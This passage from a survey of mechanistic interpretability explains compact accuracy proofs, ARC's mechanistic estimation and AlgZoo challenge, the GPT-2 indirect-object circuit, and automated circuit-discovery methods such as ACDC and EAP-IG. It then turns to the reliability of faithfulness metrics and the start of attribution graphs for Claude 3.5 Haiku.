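Proofs were more informative about networks that combine the elements of a group. Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that these networks multiply matrices, while Stander and colleagues had proposed that they use cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine the 120 ways of reordering five cards. They then turned explanations of the networks into proofs about the networks' accuracy.

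The paper's own explanation combines the two earlier ones. Each circuit relies on a set of vectors, and reordering the cards rearranges the vectors within that set. In the simplest case, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which change places as the cards do. The circuit has one neuron for every pair of vectors, 25 in all. When the network adds up the neurons' outputs, the score for a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

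This symmetry makes the proof short. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and checks it on a single pair of inputs, because all other pairs give the same result. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the right answer leads by more than that difference, the real network must also be right.

For about half the networks, the proof gave a bound near 100 per cent, taking 0.75 seconds on average compared with 2.20 for brute force. For the rest, the bound was zero. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. In the 55 per cent of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. The failed proofs helped the researchers find gaps in their understanding that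 they might otherwise have missed.

The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. Stander and colleagues had supported it with causal interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network where the explanation could not hold, the results still seemed to support it. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for cosets. A bound of zero, however, is also weak evidence against an explanation. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the coset pattern, and their own account implies it. The pattern doesn't determine many of the weights, and the proof assumes the worst case for those. Wu and colleagues add that some of their assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

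Their account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of this group much more often than another, which a difference in dimension can't explain. The smallest sets of vectors for the two contain 5 and 10 vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across the group's representations, those with smaller sets were the ones that Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned more often. This is a modest step from a circuit towards a theory of which circuits networks learn, although Wu and colleagues were explaining a pattern that was already known.

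### Estimating accuracy without running the network

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, seeks an estimate instead of a proof. The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs, whereas a "mechanistic" estimate uses only reasoning about the network's structure. The center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) sets out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. The principle is that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method always has an average squared error no greater than sampling with the same amount of computation.

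In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases made up of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. In the task its researchers studied longest, a recurrent network takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The researchers consider a network with 10 parameters fully explained and one with 32 more or less explained. They put substantial effort into one with 432 but could not fully explain it.

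The 10-parameter network reads two numbers and has two neurons, A and B, which start at zero. The researchers' analysis let them build a perfect version by hand. After reading each number *x*, it updates both neurons from their old values:

new A = *x* − A + B, or zero if that is negative

new B = A − B − *x*, or zero if that is negative.

The network scores the first position as A − B and the second as B − A. Suppose the input is 3, then 5. After the 3, A is 3 and B is 0. After the 5, A is 5 − 3 = 2 and B is still 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network chooses the first position, which holds the smaller number. In general, A ends up being the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

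The trained network works in much the same way, but its weights are less tidy. If its inputs are *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second position's lead over the first is

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. If we plot the two inputs on a plane, there are six regions with different values of *a*₀ and *a*₁. In four of them, the answer is always right. In the other two, around the line where the inputs are equal, *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in two thin wedges between that line and its own dividing line. The test inputs come from a normal distribution in which every direction on the plane is equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

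1 ÷ (2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The researchers also have a stricter test of full understanding, called surprise accounting, which measures, in bits, the coincidences an explanation relies on. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing *a*₀ with *a*₁ in four regions adds 4, and their near equality in the other two adds 22. The explanation is complete if this total of 40 is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. They think 40 is plausible, but they don't measure the amount of selection independently.

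Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-parameter network reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for this network and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers found a circuit in it. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more neurons compute related maxima, two of which leave out one earlier number. They also built a 22-neuron network by hand that extends this idea and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the errors in the approximate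 descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex. The researchers think it would be a "major research breakthrough" to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

Readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One gave a formula for the activations of four neurons, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. It explained about 99 per cent of the variance. Another reader, Keane, found that almost any ablation badly reduced accuracy, and that the network became 100 per cent accurate when all inputs except the two largest were zero. A later comment described how the neurons' activations follow a spiral over time, and how the output weights convert the spiral's angle into a position. Another commenter asked whether this argument could be used to estimate accuracy by deducing the relationships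 from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which turns the network's computation into a series of linear ones. The thread contains no full solution.

Much larger networks are easier to analyze if they are untrained. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a method that estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. In such a network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so its input is close to a normal distribution. If that distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a ReLU neuron's average output is about 0.40, which can be calculated without sampling. The method uses statistics of this kind from each layer to calculate those of the next.

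*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The contest's first networks had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 590,000 weights, more than a thousand times as many as the unsolved AlgZoo network. Size alone is therefore not the obstacle. Training adds structure that breaks the statistical shortcuts, and Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder.

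### Circuits with guarantees

Proofs can cover more than accuracy over all inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) guarantee that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a continuous range of inputs. Most circuit research tests this faithfulness only on a sample of inputs, and a tiny change to one of them might make the circuit and the network disagree.

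Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, to check whether any input in the range could make the two disagree by more than a set tolerance. Their search starts from the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still guarantee agreement. They compared this with the same search using only sample images:

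| Images | Components in network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Size of guaranteed circuit | Average time for guaranteed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
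| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A filter is a convolutional neuron together with its copies at every position in the image. The sampled searches took less than a second. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, far more than the AlgZoo networks, but the guarantee covers much less. For each circuit, it covers only three images of the same class and very small changes to their pixels, and it doesn't explain what the circuit computes.

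A stronger guarantee needs a larger circuit. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes to the digits that were five times as large, the guaranteed circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so they hardly simplified it. The share of sampled circuits that pass also depends on the test. The test in the table requires the right class's score to stay within a fixed distance of the full network's, and 19 per cent of sampled circuits for digits passed it. When the circuit only had to keep the right digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73 per cent passed.

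The same method can cover the values that replace the ablated components. Hadad and colleagues allowed any values that inputs in the range could produce, instead of using only zero or an average. Only 58 per cent of the digit circuits found with zeros and 56 per cent of those found with averages passed this test. The guaranteed circuits had 17 neurons, slightly fewer than either of the other kinds, so a guarantee doesn't always require extra components.

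Finding the smallest circuit is a separate problem. Suppose a circuit has three components, two of which cancel each other. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm. A search that tries removing one component at a time will therefore keep all three, even though one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit must pass both kinds of test and certain conditions on the ranges hold. Exact verification takes far more computation as networks grow, and they acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models.

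### Does an explanation have to be a proof?

Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so the Alignment Research Center regards full understanding of the AlgZoo networks as practically a prerequisite for full understanding of language models. The argument is strong if "full" means an exact account of every weight, but weaker for partial understanding, because a large model has more neurons available and might do the same task in a way that is easier to follow.

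Cammarata claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This is compatible with the failure on 432 parameters because Cammarata is using a different standard, which is describing what individual neurons do. The Alignment Research Center's researchers could describe five of the 16 neurons in their unsolved network, but they could not calculate how often all 16 together give the right answer.

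An explanation can be useful without passing the stricter test. Cammarata and colleagues understood curve detectors well enough to build working ones by hand, without proving anything about InceptionV1's accuracy. Wu and colleagues built on the coset pattern even though it gave a bound of zero. Conversely, a brute-force proof gives a perfect bound but no insight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess explanations that researchers have found by other methods, and says these proofs test many of the qualities of a good explanation, including accuracy and simplicity.

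Partial explanations are least useful for ruling out rare failures. An account that covers 99 per cent of a model's behaviour may miss the one case in a million that matters, and random sampling may never find it either. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to record structure as training adds it, use this record to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The estimate would not require any examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center wants an algorithm to do the analysis, so people might not need to understand the model, and the center doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. If the plan works, it could give an accurate failure rate for a large model even if no one can describe the model's circuits.

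## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and automated circuit search

Exact explanations have so far worked only for networks much smaller than any practical language model. In larger models, researchers usually choose one behaviour, look for the components that produce it and test the result on sample prompts. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this prediction through the model's attention heads.

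"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on sentences built from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. It measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

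### Seven classes of heads

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads. In the example sentence, they work as follows:

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "and" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
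| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "and" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
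| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | one or both names | replaces the name movers if they are missing |

The induction heads find "and" by the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, but here their output works as a pointer to the first "John" instead of a prediction of the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this. The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry the pointer to the last position, where it enters the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

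### Path patching

The researchers discovered the classes in reverse order, starting from the output. Ordinary activation patching was too blunt for this, because every later component reacts when a head's output changes. They developed path patching to measure only the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
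2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and freeze every other head at its original output. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them. The routes through MLPs stay open and count as part of the direct effect.

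With the logits as the receiver, three heads, the name movers, stood out because patching them sharply lowered the logit difference. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's output-value matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Next they made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Making the values of those heads the receiver then led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

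The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for where it first appeared. By patching in outputs from altered sentences, the researchers could reverse either signal or replace the name with a random one. The results fit a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

where a signal counts as 1 if it is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is random. With the right position and a random name, the formula gives 2.31 and the measured value was 2.45. With both reversed, it gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Few explanations of a language model's behaviour have yielded numbers this specific.

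### Faithful but not complete

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over three-name sentences from the same template. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. They left the MLPs intact. Ablating all the MLPs except the first gave the wrong name the higher logit, with a difference of −1.1, so the circuit depends on components that the explanation leaves out.

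A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and needs only one, each copy is perfectly faithful alone but incomplete. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that their scores stay close. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers could try only a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the scores. A greedy search for the worst case, adding one head to the set at a time, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. The worst sets mixed heads from different classes, and they could not tell what the circuit was missing.

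Minimality requires each head in the circuit to matter when some suitable set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, at 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. Removing one of the weakest backup heads changed the score only from 0.45 to 0.41.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, even though it is less complete. The negative heads partly explain this, since removing them from the larger circuit raises its score to 4.07, above the full model's. Leaving out heads that lower the score can offset the effect of leaving out heads that raise it.

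### Heads that take over and heads that resist

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, were now moving the name to the output. The negative heads also suppressed "Mary" less strongly, and one began to promote it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

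Ablation alone would therefore make the name movers look unimportant, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. Path patching avoids this error by freezing the other heads. The team suspected, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. Of the eight backup heads, four resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly follow "John".

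It is also unclear why a model would learn heads that lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, since a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than a less confident one.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model works by detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4 per cent. The increase supports the account, but it is smaller than the three-step algorithm implies. The algorithm discards both names when each appears twice, yet the model still ranked "Mary" higher 77 per cent of the time. It must be using information that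 the algorithm leaves out.

This work did not produce a theory of which heads other models will learn. A first look at GPT-2 medium found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of them attended to neither name. Later evidence is more encouraging for universality. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that the circuits for this task were consistent across Pythia models of different sizes.

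### Removing one edge at a time

Finding this circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that part with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the nodes of the graph, and two matching sets of prompts: clean ones that produce the behaviour and corrupted ones that don't. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

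1. Start with the full graph and visit its nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
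5. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. The search runs the prompts about once per edge, and GPT-2 small has some 32,000 edges between its heads and MLPs. A search on 50 indirect-object prompts took eight minutes on a data-centre GPU, while more detailed searches sometimes took hours.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task it returned nine heads, all from the known 26. It found the negative heads only at a much lower threshold, where it also returned many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because they lower the logit difference and a search for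 a high score removes them.

ACDC's results also depended on the replacement values. Conmy and colleagues measured agreement with the hand-made circuit on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with values from corrupted prompts but only 0.54 with zeros. On two toy transformers whose circuits were known exactly, zeros worked perfectly and values from corrupted prompts worked badly.

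Redundancy is a problem for any search that removes edges one at a time. If either of two edges is enough for the task, the algorithm discards the first one it tries and then has to keep the other, so which edge it keeps depends more on the order of the search than on the model.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC is slow because it measures each effect separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects together with edge attribution patching, or EAP. They use the backward pass, the calculation that tells a training program how to change each weight. It also gives a gradient for each activation, which is how much the score would change per unit of change in that activation. For each edge,

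estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation.

Activations are lists of numbers, so the formula multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The researchers average the size of the effect over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. Each pair takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

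EAP agreed with hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice their size. A rough ranking of edges is still often enough to find a circuit. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges before running ACDC on the rest.

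EAP makes a worse error when the gradient is zero at an edge that matters. Suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score equals whatever the edge carries, up to a maximum of 1. Corrupting the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0. But small changes around 3 don't affect the score, so the gradient there is zero and EAP estimates an effect of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Their method is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

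estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × (1 ÷ *m*) × sum of the gradients at *m* blends,

where blend *k* is the corrupted prompt's embedding plus *k* ÷ *m* of the difference between the clean embedding and the corrupted one. In the example, five evenly spaced blends would make the edge carry 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, and 100 blends would give −0.99. Hanna and colleagues found five blends sufficient in practice.

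| Method | How it scores an edge | Cost on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | corrupts the edge and measures the change | about 32,000 forward passes |
| EAP | uses the gradient at the clean prompt | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG | averages the gradient over five blends | about five times as much as EAP |

Hanna and colleagues compared the two faster methods on six tasks, aiming for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high rank to one essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. On the indirect-object task, which made circuit search popular, both faster methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from true patching effects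 quickly passed 0.8.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares search methods on common tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG had the best average performance on it, with other gradient-based methods close behind.

### Learning to search

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a single agent to prune circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. The behaviours were four versions each of three familiar tasks. The agent begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the edges leaving one component, or stop. Its reward grows with the share of edges removed and drops steeply if faithfulness falls below a target.

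Khadka then froze the agent and tried it on seven behaviours not used in training, where it returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. Earlier studies had named 44 important components for six of these behaviours, and the circuits contained 42 of them. Brief further training reduced the circuits to between 290 and 700 edges, with faithfulness from 0.89 to nearly 1. The agent has therefore learned something general about pruning, but a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation. The agent also needs a new EAP-IG ranking for each behaviour, so it refines an existing search more than it replaces one.

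### Causal scrubbing

An automated search returns a set of edges but does not show what they compute. Even perfect faithfulness would not confirm a researcher's description of each part. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The researcher first specifies which properties of the input each part of the circuit depends on. If the specification is right, a part's activation on one input can replace its activation on another input that shares those properties. The test makes such replacements throughout the network at once, and fills the supposedly irrelevant parts with activations from random inputs. A large fall in performance counts against the hypothesis.

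Wang and colleagues used the same principle to test their claim that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. If the claim is right, replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence that has a different name in the same position should make little difference. This replacement had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in outputs with the wrong position had at least 88 per cent of that effect.

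Causal scrubbing would check all such claims together, but it treats each path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out, so the full test is often impractical.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers make at least six choices when they test a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists them: the size of the nodes, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of copying, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices, so their scores are not directly comparable.

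Whether a test ablates nodes or edges can greatly affect how accurate a circuit appears. The indirect-object circuit specifies connections between heads, but its discoverers tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads in place, including those that are not part of the circuit. In circuits for a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of the circuit's nodes than when they kept only the selected connections.

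The replacement value determines what the circuit has to explain. Three-name sentences have the same grammar as the originals, with names in the same places, so an average over them preserves the information that a name should come next and removes only what distinguishes "Mary" from "John". A high score then shows that the circuit explains how the model chooses between the names, but not that it explains why the model expects a name at all. This is not a problem if researchers say which ablation they used and limit their claims to match. Scores from different ablations can't establish that one circuit is better than another, because they test how well the circuits explain different things.

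### New prompts, new circuits

A circuit found on one sample of prompts should also be found on another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the original prompts to make 100 datasets and ran the whole search on each. In other experiments they generated new prompts, paraphrased them, or changed the corruption and the method's settings. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, score 50 ÷ 150, or one third.

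The circuits varied greatly under nearly every kind of change, including paraphrasing. Approximating the patching effects explains only part of this variation. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effects for individual sentences in the indirect-object task, and these differed widely. An edge's importance is therefore an average over very different cases. Choosing a cutoff then magnifies small changes in that average. If the edges ranked 95th to 105th have almost equal scores, a slightly different sample will change which of them enter a circuit of 100 edges.

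A better search removes some of this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a revised attribution method, CEAP, and tests it on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Across resampled datasets, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were similarly faithful. But different sentence templates for the same task activated distinct circuits, a difference that averaging over more prompts can't remove, so the researchers ran a separate search for each template.

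Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against small changes in the data. They delete each example with probability *p*, run any search method on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component enters the circuit if the searches select it more often than a threshold *t*, and stays out if they reject it more often than *t*. Otherwise the method makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

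*r* = log(1.5 − *t*) ÷ log *p*, rounded down.

For example, deleting 90 per cent of the examples each time and requiring 95 per cent agreement protects against five changes. On language tasks, the certified circuits used up to 80 per cent fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. In image models, they were up to 56 per cent more accurate on unusual images.

These gains suggest that many unstable components were of little use. The guarantee covers only stability, so a search that always made the same mistake would pass. A new template would also require far more than five changes, since it alters every prompt. If a search picks each of two interchangeable edges about half the time, neither can be certified, even though the model needs one of them.

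### When different circuits do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether circuits with different edges are also different mechanisms. In their task, a sequence such as A B C D appears in the input, A B C appears again later, and the model must predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits in total.

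Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges without being specialised for those bands, a pattern they call "phantom specialization". Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band had edges of its own, but the extra edges from one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Repeated searches within one band returned different edges that served the same function, as one would expect if a greedy search chooses arbitrarily among redundant routes.

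A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To rule this out, the team trained small transformers that copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the test detected the difference in all six. On the copying task itself, the smallest advantage it could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same result.

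Overlap is therefore a poor measure of whether circuits agree, and Hanna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing tasks. Their circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, shared many nodes with their circuit for naming a country's capital (Jaccard index 0.58). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better check than measuring overlap.

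By this standard, much of the instability under resampling may be harmless to a claim about the mechanism, though it still rules out strong claims about individual edges. Keeping only the edges that most runs select, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, is a sensible precaution. A circuit that stops working when the wording changes is a more serious problem, because the researcher has then explained a template rather than the task. The indirect-object circuit is open to this objection. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that it can fail systematically on ordinary inputs, which its high average score did not reveal.

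## Tracing single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

The indirect-object circuit leaves the MLPs unexplained. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published two papers on tracing answers through the MLPs as well, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings. The method gives a circuit for one answer to one prompt, rather than for a whole task.

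### Replacing neurons with features

Because of superposition, many researchers built their circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer and learns to copy a layer's activations:

features = ReLU(W_enc × activations)

reconstruction = W_dec × features

The autoencoder has a hidden layer much wider than the layer it copies, and training penalises it for using many features at once. It therefore learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sentiment.

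These features are awkward to build circuits from. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that a typical one combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Anyone tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP would have to follow all of those neurons. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the neurons. It is useful only if the prediction is good, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. This survey mentions that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, transcoders did worse than autoencoders trained on the MLP's output.

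Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

predicted MLP output at layer *i* = sum over layers *j* ≤ *i* of W_dec(*j* → *i*) × features at layer *j*.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the circuits. Models often strengthen the same signal in one layer after another, and ordinary transcoders need a new feature each time. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them all into features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter one hides. If the real model works that way, the shorter graph misdescribes it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a broader objection from a post by Lange and colleagues,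 that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 22 per cent. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original. The two agreed on about half the prompts. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

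That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement model for each prompt. They add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The corrected model, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would do this even if the transcoder were poor, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

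### Building and pruning the graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum. Ameisen and colleagues draw it as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of an edge is

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target,

and the edges into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a Texas feature (activation 4, weight 0.75), 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error term. Its input is 6, and the graph predicts that without the Texas feature it would be 3.

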